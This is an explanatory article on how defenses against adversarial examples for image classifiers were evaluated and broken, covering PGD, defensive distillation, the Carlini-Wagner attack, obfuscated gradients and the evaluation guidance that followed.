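# Broken defenses against adversarial examples and evaluation norms at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

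## What a defense claims and how it is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. It is usually an image with pixel changes that a person barely notices. A defense is a change to the model, its training or the handling of its inputs that is meant to make such attacks fail. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, already counted more than 200 papers proposing defenses. Other researchers have broken most of the defenses they attacked.

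The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy ("the Symposium") is one of the leading computer security conferences, and it has published both defenses and the attacks that defeated them. Carlini (2024) pointed out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that two defense papers the Symposium accepted in 2023 and 2024 report mathematically impossible results. To see why the results are impossible, a reader needs to understand what a defense paper claims and what a test of that claim can establish, but doesn't need advanced mathematics.

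### A handwritten seven

Much of this research uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, and each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Carlini alters an image of a 7 in three ways, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The first version is brighter all over, the second is darker all over, and the third has some pixels brightened and others darkened. All three still look like a 7, but a simple classifier labels the third one a 0 because Carlini chose which pixels to brighten and darken to cause that error.

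The choice of changes to an input matters far more than their size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples", compared random changes with chosen ones on MNIST. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. With changes chosen to cause errors, averaging about 0.06 per pixel, accuracy was 0%.

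In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an explanation of adversarial examples that applies even to the simplest models. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, every change pushes the total the same way, shifting it by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, weights all of size 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the shift is 19.6, ignoring the limits on pixel values at 0 and 1. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.7. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

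### The parts of a robustness claim

A typical claim in a strong defense paper is 95% accuracy on MNIST against changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. Written out in full, it has four parts:

- A dataset, here MNIST.
- A max-norm bound, written $\epsilon$, which limits how far the attacker may change any single pixel. The attacker may change all of them at once.
- The attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense. In a black-box attack the attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs.
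- A robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

For a classifier $f$ and test images $x$ with correct labels $y$, the true robust accuracy is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \,\big],$$

where $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. The words "for every" make this a demanding definition. One bad variant of an image is enough for that image to count as a failure.

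The bound is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset. People can often still read an MNIST digit after noise of 0.3, but in CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, noise of 0.2 makes most images unrecognizable. The usual bound on CIFAR-10 is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.03.

The bound and the attacker's knowledge are part of what security researchers call a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants. The attacker may want any wrong label or one in particular. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on a threat model partly because without one, no experiment could contradict the defense's claim. An attack must also stay within the threat model to break the defense. If a defense paper claims robustness to changes of up to 0.3, someone who fools the model with changes of 0.4 has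 learned something useful about the model but has not broken the defense.

### Projected gradient descent

Researchers cannot try every permitted variant of an image, so they search for one that the model misclassifies. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard search method. PGD uses the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker adjusts the image's pixels to raise the loss while keeping the model's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it.

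1. Start from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, its sign shows whether brightening or darkening raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back. Any pixel that is now more than $\epsilon$ away from its value in the original image returns to the edge of the permitted range, and any pixel below 0 or above 1 returns to that limit.
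5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then give the result to the classifier.

In symbols, with $x$ for the original image and $x_t$ for the image after $t$ steps,

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Proj}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t, y))\big).$$

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.3$ and 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel with an original value of 0.6 may therefore range from 0.3 to 0.9. If the random start puts it at 0.7 and every step brightens it, it reaches 0.9 after 20 steps, and the projection keeps it there for the remaining 20. The projection has to limit the distance from the original image. Because each step is only 0.01, a projection that limited the distance from the previous step's image would never change the pixel, and a long enough run would move it well outside the bound.

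The older fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea in a single step of size $\epsilon$. Though crude, it raised the error rate of a simple MNIST classifier to 99.9% at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

PGD can get stuck on a local peak of the loss while a higher one exists elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached had very similar heights, so on their networks a few restarts come close to the highest loss that a gradient-based search can find. This result doesn't carry over to a defense that interferes with the gradients.

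### Why a failed attack proves little

If PGD finds a misclassified variant for 40 out of 100 test images, robust accuracy on the 100 images is at most 60%. Anyone can confirm this by running the model on the 40 variants. For each of the other 60 images, either the model classifies every permitted variant correctly or the search missed a misclassified one. The robust accuracy reported in a defense paper is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it.

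The error rate on held-out images is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on new ones, but Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that error measured under attack is always biased downwards. They call the gap between the true and measured error the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Results from Mądry and colleagues show how the measured error depends on the effort put into the attack. All the rows below describe one MNIST network at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

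| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

This network is a good one and its drop is mild, but the gap is much larger for some other defenses. Uesato and colleagues tested PixelDefend, a defense that cleans up images before classifying them, and measured 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the kind of attack its designers had used and less than 10% under a stronger one. A common cause of such gaps is gradient masking, where the gradients stop being useful to an attacker although the adversarial examples still exist.

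A poor implementation can also make an attack weak. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored each attack by how close it came, across all sizes of bound, to the best result that any tested attack had achieved. On CIFAR-10, the PGD variant APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss function caused the difference. The same model would have appeared far more robust to someone using the second library.

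### The grey image

Some results are too good to be correct, whatever attack produced them, and in one case this can be shown without running an experiment. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each pixel by up to $\epsilon = 0.5$. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of 0.5, so the attacker can turn every test image, whatever digit it showed, into the same uniform grey square.

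The classifier now has to label identical inputs. Any label it gives is right for only one class out of ten, so with equally many images in each class its accuracy is 10%. Guessing at random doesn't help. If the classifier answers each digit $k$ with probability $p_k$, its expected accuracy is the sum of $p_k/10$ over the ten digits, which is again 10% because the probabilities add up to 1. (With unequal classes, the ceiling is the share of the largest class.) The true robust accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy under this one permitted attack, so if a paper reports more than 10% at this bound, the attack it used was less effective than replacing every image with a grey square.

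Mądry and colleagues used this argument as early as 2017 against a paper that had reported 70% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.7$, and they noted that the paper's evaluation used only the fast gradient sign method. A reviewer can apply the argument just by reading the axes of a chart.

### Attackers who know the defense

Below the grey limit, a reviewer has to judge the attack itself. The evaluator can use either a fixed set of attacks or an adaptive attack. A fixed set consists of published algorithms that the evaluator runs with the same settings on every model. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat the specific defense under test, using knowledge of how that defense works.

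Fixed sets of attacks make models comparable, and public leaderboards built on them helped to clear up a confusing literature. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) attributes the leaderboards' reliability partly to their exclusion of defenses that were hard to evaluate, such as those with random or non-differentiable parts. A fixed set shows very little about an unfamiliar defense. Carlini illustrates this with a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which an attacker breaks by shifting back 13. If the designer changes the shift to 14, the old attack fails, but the cipher is no safer. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) concluded that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own analysis and often its own loss function.

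The assumption that the attacker knows the defense comes from cryptography. In *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that the correspondents must be able to change the key at will. Kerckhoffs specified that the tables, codebooks and machines should not need to be secret, because if too many people hold a secret system, any engagement may give it away. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes more generally that secrets should be few and easy to replace, and quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version, "the enemy knows the system".

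Computer security adopted the rule as "open design". Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in 1975 that openness also lets many reviewers examine a mechanism without weakening it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* (2005) reproduces their wording.

In a defense against adversarial examples, the system consists of the architecture, the weights and any processing of the inputs. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the model. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output doesn't qualify, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

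A white-box test is more useful than a test against a less informed attacker, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, and the reverse does not hold. Robustness against less informed attackers is still worth something, since real attackers often don't have a company's weights. But keeping the weights secret is poor protection by itself. Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples made for one network also fool another network trained on different images.

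### Better defenses and the limits of the bound

Two approaches have withstood attacks better than the rest. In adversarial training, the model learns to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry and colleagues used it to reach 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest PGD attack, compared with 87.3% on unaltered images. A certified defense includes a proof that no change within a stated bound alters the prediction for a given input, so even a stronger attack within that bound cannot change the prediction. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that for the common kind based on random noise, the proven bounds are typically smaller than changes a person could notice.

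All of this assumes the max-norm bound, which real attackers need not respect. Someone disguising malware can rewrite as much of the program as they like, as long as it still does its damage. Someone trying to fool an image classifier can rotate the picture, which changes many pixels by a lot without changing what the picture means. Carlini and colleagues defend the bound as a well-defined exercise. They argue that a model that fails within it will almost certainly fail against less constrained attackers, although a model that passes may still fail against them. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to such bounded changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

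## Defensive distillation at the Symposium, 2016 to 2017

In 2016 the Symposium published defensive distillation, a defense that cut the success rate of an established attack from about 95% to 0.5%. In 2017 it published an attack that succeeded against the same defense every time. Defensive distillation had made the network's internal scores so large that the gradients attackers relied on were rounded to zero, but the adversarial examples still existed.

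### Training at a high temperature

A classifier network first computes a score for each class, known as a logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_l/T}}.$$

The constant $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities. If two classes have logits of 5 and 0, the first gets a probability of 99.3% at $T=1$ and 51.2% at $T=100$.

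Distillation began as a way to shrink networks, by training a small one on the probabilities that a large one produces. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defense:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature $T$.
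2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same $T$ and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at $T$.
4. Deploy the second network at $T=1$.

They had two main reasons to expect robustness. First, ordinary labels push a network towards full certainty even on an ambiguous digit. They expected soft labels to stop it from fitting the training images too tightly, so that it would behave more consistently near them. Second, they differentiated the softmax and showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every probability less sensitive to every pixel. They expected this lower sensitivity to remain when the temperature returned to $T=1$, since the weights stay the same, but said this needed more formal analysis.

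Papernot and colleagues tested the defense with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. They used it on 100 test images, targeting each of the nine other classes in turn and changing at most 112 pixels. At $T=100$, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. The gradients also became much smaller. On CIFAR-10, 7,908 of the 10,000 test images had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. They took this as a sign of a smoother model.

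They acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but wrote that the defense "does not start an arms race between defenders and attackers". Their reasons were that existing attacks were approximately optimal against any model and that it wasn't clear how an attacker who knew of the defense could adapt.

### Logits a hundred times larger

The argument about sensitivity holds for fixed logits, but training at a high temperature changes them. To produce a given probability at $T=100$, the logits must be 100 times as far apart as at $T=1$, so a gap of 5 between two classes can become a gap of 500. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, and the less likely class gets a probability of about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. The deployed network runs at $T=1$, without that division, and the same class gets $e^{-500}$, about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is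 about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero.

With two classes, a current class $s$ and the attacker's target $t$, the gradient of the target's probability at $T=1$ is

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x} = F_t\,(1-F_t)\,\frac{\partial (z_t - z_s)}{\partial x}.$$

Once $F_t$ is stored as zero, the whole product is zero, however strongly the pixels affect the logits. An attacker who follows this gradient can't tell which pixels to change. Yet multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the predicted class, which depends only on which logit is largest.

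Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed the stretching by measurement in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). The absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at $T=100$. The vanished gradients are a case of gradient masking. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) traces that term to Papernot and coauthors, who had found that black-box attacks break defensive distillation.

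### A small change to an old attack

Carlini and Wagner's short paper of July 2016 broke the defense by repairing JSMA, an attack that ranks pixels by how much they favor the target class over the others. The version that Papernot and colleagues had run on distilled networks failed because it used gradients of the probabilities, which had vanished. The version originally published used gradients of the logits, but it failed because it gave every logit the same weight, even those of classes that had no chance of being predicted. It could reject a pixel that helped the target class because the same pixel also raised the logit of the least likely class, and distillation magnified such irrelevant differences.

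Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax and taking gradients of the resulting probabilities. The division doesn't change which logit is largest, so any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the deployed one. They also simplified the ranking formula and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. On MNIST at $T=100$, the repaired attack reached its chosen target for 96.4% of images and changed about 36 of the 784 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The comparison is a little unfair because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

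In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported a further success for the defense in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. Distillation at $T=100$ cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method on MNIST from 88.03% to under 1.5%. This attack, too, was an existing one that they had not adapted to the defense.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

The attack that the Symposium published in 2017 doesn't need to know the temperature. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from an image $x$ and a target class $t$ and look for the change $\delta$ that minimizes

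$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x+\delta),$$

with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. The first term is the size of the change. The second is a loss that is high while the network still prefers another class, and $c$ sets the balance between them. (PGD, which came later, fixes the permitted size in advance.) The loss is

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The difference inside measures how far the target trails the strongest other class. With $\kappa = 0$ the loss reaches zero as soon as the target draws level, and from then on only the size of the change matters. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attacker aim for a win by that margin.

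If a distilled network shown a picture of a 7 outputs a logit of 500 for "7" and 0 for every other digit, and the target is "1", the loss is the logit for "7" minus the logit for "1", which is 500. The gradient of this loss contains no exponentials that could round to zero.

If $c$ is too small, the image hardly changes and keeps its label, while if it is too large, the first steps move too quickly towards the target class and the result is further from the original than necessary. On an ordinary MNIST network, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, though with needlessly large changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran 20 rounds of binary search for the best $c$, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round.

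No single value of $c$ works well for losses built on probabilities, even without distillation. For one such loss, the average gradient was $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to start changing the original image is then hundreds of thousands of times too large near the adversarial example. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so one value works throughout. In a comparison of seven losses on an undefended network, with randomly chosen targets, the logit loss succeeded every time. The same formula with probabilities in place of logits succeeded between 44% and 74% of the time, depending on how the attack kept pixels within range.

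The attack has three versions, one for each common measure of how much an image has changed. The Euclidean version uses the formula directly. To minimize the number of changed pixels, the attacker runs the Euclidean version repeatedly, freezing the pixel that contributed least after each run, until the attack fails. For the max-norm, the attacker penalizes every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth after each success.

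All three versions succeeded on 100% of images against networks distilled at $T=100$, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average size of the change each needed for a random target.

| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
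| Largest change to a pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation nearly doubled two of the CIFAR-10 figures, but the largest change to any pixel still averaged 0.023, within the bound of about 0.03 that researchers now usually set for that dataset.

Carlini and Wagner also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA became less successful as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With their new Euclidean attack, temperature had no effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example found (the correlation was −0.05).

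Carlini and Wagner broke the defense a second way, without using gradients from the distilled network. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network, setting $\kappa$ high so that this network misclassified them by a wide margin, and tried them on the distilled one. At $\kappa = 40$, practically all of them fooled the distilled network too. Transfer between two ordinary networks needed only $\kappa = 20$, so distillation had made it somewhat harder.

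Dividing the logits by $T$ did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distillation, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. Breaking distillation may not have required attacks as complex as theirs, though, since *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler ones also succeed. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still cites the originally reported fall from 95% to under 0.5%, calling it a "remarkable improvement" and crediting it to the smaller gradients.

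### The defenders' variant

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could now evade the original defense and named two ways it failed. An attacker could train an undefended copy of the network and transfer adversarial examples from it. The defense also suffered from gradient masking.

Their variant uses $T=1$ throughout instead of a high temperature. The first network processes each training image about 20 times with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons on each pass. The variation in the logits between passes measures the network's uncertainty about that image. The second network has an extra "outlier" class, and its training labels split the probability between the correct class and the outlier class, with more going to the outlier class when the uncertainty is higher. The second network should then classify an adversarial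 example either correctly or as an outlier.

The variant's accuracy on unaltered MNIST images was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% without the defense. It handled a large share of the adversarial examples from the fast gradient method and JSMA, as long as the changes were small. The Carlini and Wagner attack could still evade it when $\kappa$ was between 2 and 2.5, a range Papernot and McDaniel called an "evasion window". Results were similar when they transferred adversarial examples from other networks, which is evidence against gradient masking. They tested only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. No one seems to have published an independent test of the variant since.

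### Rejected for lack of insight

Euro S&P, the Symposium's European sister conference, rejected the attack paper before the Symposium considered it. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, recalls that he and Wagner had planned to send the paper to AISec, a workshop, because the attack seemed so simple. When AISec moved its deadline, they submitted to Euro S&P instead. One early review was a single sentence telling them to try a machine learning venue. The reviewers' final criticisms included "no real insights" and "limited novelty". By 2022 the paper was the sixth most cited from any computer security conference, though Carlini considers citations a terrible measure of impact and attributes most of its success to luck.

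He thinks the paper was right to base attacks on gradient descent. Other researchers were designing elaborate heuristics for picking pixels, which worked on undefended networks but were very hard to adapt to defended ones. He is also glad that the paper defined its distances clearly and compared the attack thoroughly with earlier ones.

He mainly regrets the attack's complexity. The elaborate optimizer, the binary search and the method for keeping pixels in range each improved results by around 5%, but together they made the attack slow and hard to understand. He considers PGD better because it omits them. The paper also leaves out years of earlier research on attacking machine learning, doesn't name the attack, and covers only small changes to an existing input. Two of its equations are wrong, although the attack doesn't use them.

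### Ten detectors

By 2017 some researchers were trying to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In November of that year Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Six were much weaker than believed even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. All ten failed against an attacker who knew the detector and wrote a loss function to evade it.

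One method added a second network that judged whether an image was adversarial. Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into a single classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial", whose logit was the largest exactly when the detector flagged the image. They then ran the unchanged 2017 attack on the merged classifier. It succeeded every time on MNIST, and the average Euclidean change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

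Another detector broke each image down into statistical components and checked for unusual weight on the minor ones, which adversarial MNIST digits showed. They did so because the pixels along the border of a real MNIST digit are almost always black, and typical attacks lighten them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

The hardest detector to beat ran the network repeatedly with dropout and rejected images on which the outputs disagreed. When Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and detector as before, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, and it would have seemed effective if they had stopped there. The disagreement score was computed from probabilities, so again no good value of $c$ existed. They then fixed several random dropout patterns, computed the logit loss for each resulting network and minimized the average. This raised the success rate to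 98% but required changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, though still invisible. They judged this detector to be the only one of the ten that was not completely broken.

The distillation variant that Papernot and McDaniel had proposed in May uses both dropout uncertainty and an outlier class. The standard attack succeeded 100% of the time against a detector that relied only on an outlier class. Neither result tests the combination, but both give reason to doubt that it would have withstood an attack with a loss function designed for it.

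## Obfuscated gradients and written guidance, 2018 to 2022

By 2018, testing a defense against iterative attacks such as PGD was normal practice, and a new group of defenses appeared to withstand them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that most of these defenses blocked the search for adversarial examples without removing the examples. They called the cause "obfuscated gradients", meaning gradient masking built into a defense's design rather than learned by a network during training. There are three kinds of obfuscated gradients, and each needs a different attack.

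### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because some step in the defense has no usable slope or is numerically unstable. For example, a defense might round every pixel to one decimal place before classifying the image, so that 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4. Since such tiny changes don't affect the output, the gradient is zero and doesn't show PGD how to change the image.

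Athalye and colleagues attacked such defenses with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defense as it is, but swaps the troublesome step for a smooth stand-in when computing gradients. Rounding barely changes a pixel, so a natural stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. With a bound of 8/255, one step on the 0.44 pixel goes like this:

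1. Round the image and classify it. The network receives 0.4 for this pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded pixel. Suppose it is 2, meaning that a brighter pixel would raise the loss.
3. Carry the gradient back through the rounding. The exact calculation multiplies 2 by a slope of 0 and gives 0. BPDA multiplies it by 1 and gives 2.
4. Move the pixel up by 8/255, or about 0.031. It is now 0.471, which rounds to 0.5.

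The network's input has changed by 0.1, about three times as much as the attacker changed the pixel. The same change would have moved a pixel of 0.41 only to 0.441, which still rounds to 0.4, so the stand-in gradient is only approximate. It is good enough for the attack to work, although the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass still has to use the real rounding. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defense and completely ineffective against another.

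Thermometer encoding, one of the defenses they broke this way, turns each pixel into a row of on-off values. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers' own attack for these discrete inputs left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 50%. BPDA replaced each on-off step with a ramp and cut accuracy to 0%. A version that added adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone. The model had trained against the designers' weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

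### Random and very deep defenses

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that change something at random for each input. One defense enlarged the image to a random size and then placed it at a random position within a black border. A gradient that an attacker computes for one size and position may be useless for the next. The remedy, known as expectation over transformation, is to average. If $t$ is the random transformation and $f$ the classifier, then

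$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

At each step the attacker draws $k$ new transformations and follows the average gradient. The designers had tried an attack on a small fixed set of sizes and positions, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and had dismissed anything larger as "computationally impossible". The averaged attack reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only when the classifier got the image wrong in all ten trials. Against another defense, which switches off neurons at random, ten samples per step were enough.

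Vanishing and exploding gradients typically arise when a defense runs a long computation before classifying the image. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to clean up the image in many small steps. Differentiating through these steps is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, and the gradient vanishes or explodes. BPDA works here too, by treating the cleaning process as the identity function when computing the gradient.

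A second option is reparameterization. Defense-GAN replaces each input with a similar image that its generator network can produce, and classifies that image instead. The attacker can adjust the generator's input $z$ instead of the pixels, looking for an output $G(z)$ that resembles the original digit but fools the classifier. A perfect version of the defense would leave such an image unchanged, because the generator can already produce it, so the attacker doesn't need to differentiate through the replacement step. Athalye and colleagues found such images, which showed that even a perfect version of the defense would be vulnerable. But Defense-GAN's actual replacement step is an imperfect search, and it altered the images enough to make the attack fail, so the researchers fell back on BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time.

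### Nine defenses at one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). By their count, 13 papers proposed defenses, and nine of these claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The team's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially.

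| Defense | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixels into on-off values | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects inputs at unusual distances from their neighbors | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
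| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Cleans the image with a generative model | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Substitutes an image from a generator | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples from an earlier model | None | 15% |

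The rows are hard to compare because the defenses used three different datasets and several bounds. The two defenses that didn't obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The attacks reduced the accuracy of the version by Mądry and colleagues to 47%, in line with what its designers had claimed. Cascade adversarial training also matched its designers' modest claims. It kept about 15% accuracy at half the usual bound, where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%. Its designers knew the figure was low because they had run a strong attack themselves.

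A careful reader could have noticed warning signs in several of the defense papers' results. Athalye and colleagues list five: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, an unbounded attack still fails on some images, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss, or a larger bound doesn't help the attacker. In all five cases, an attacker with an advantage does no better than one without it. In the thermometer paper, for example, images made to fool a different model cut the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack cut it only to 80%.

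The designers reacted mildly. In a March 2018 *Wired* article, reproduced by Zeus News, Bo Li, a coauthor of the paper on local intrinsic dimensionality, said that such feedback helps researchers make progress. Zachary Lipton, who had worked on activation pruning, hadn't studied the analysis closely but found it plausible that all existing defenses could be evaded. PixelDefend's lead author and Google declined to comment. Athalye and colleagues also report that Li's team said it had not meant its detector as a defense, and that the team behind input transformations suggested their method may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it patches images.

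### The 2019 checklist

Good venues kept accepting papers with weak evaluations. In 2018, NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, gave a defense called AmI a spotlight, reserved for the top 3% of submissions. In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, whose entire abstract is "No.", Carlini (2019) found the defense completely ineffective.

In February 2019, Carlini and eight colleagues published their advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The group included Papernot, who had designed defensive distillation, and Mądry. Most of their checks compare two results when it is known in advance which should be higher, so a reviewer can apply them to a finished paper.

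| Expected result | Likely error if it doesn't hold |
|---|---|
| Iterative attacks beat single-step ones | The iterative attack is stuck, or its step size is wrong |
| Adaptive attacks beat all others | The evaluator hasn't fitted the attack to the defense |
| Gradient-free attacks do worse than gradient-based ones | The defense masks its gradients |
| The model fails once its protective parts are gone | Some other component is blocking the attack |
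| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | The attack stopped too early |
| No reported accuracy is mathematically impossible | The attack misses adversarial examples that must exist |

A gradient-free attack uses only the model's outputs, so broken gradients don't affect it. If it succeeds on images where PGD failed, PGD's failure was due to the gradients rather than to robustness. This check is less reliable for randomized models, because the gradient-free attacks of the time did poorly against them. For those models, Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the random choices to a single value. If the attack still fails, randomness was not the cause.

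Removing components works on the same principle. Designers often add parts that don't provide security, for example to repair a side effect of the defense. The evaluator removes the protective parts and attacks what is left. If the model still looks robust, one of the remaining parts is interfering with the attack.

One impossible result is accuracy above chance at a bound of 0.5, because an attacker can then turn any image solid grey. Euclidean distance on MNIST has a similar limit. A typical digit is less than 9 away from an image with a different label, so a claim of robustness beyond that distance can't be right.

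Evaluators also have to combine the results of different attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, so a paper that reports only the stronger one will give 60%, but an attacker who can try both leaves 30%.

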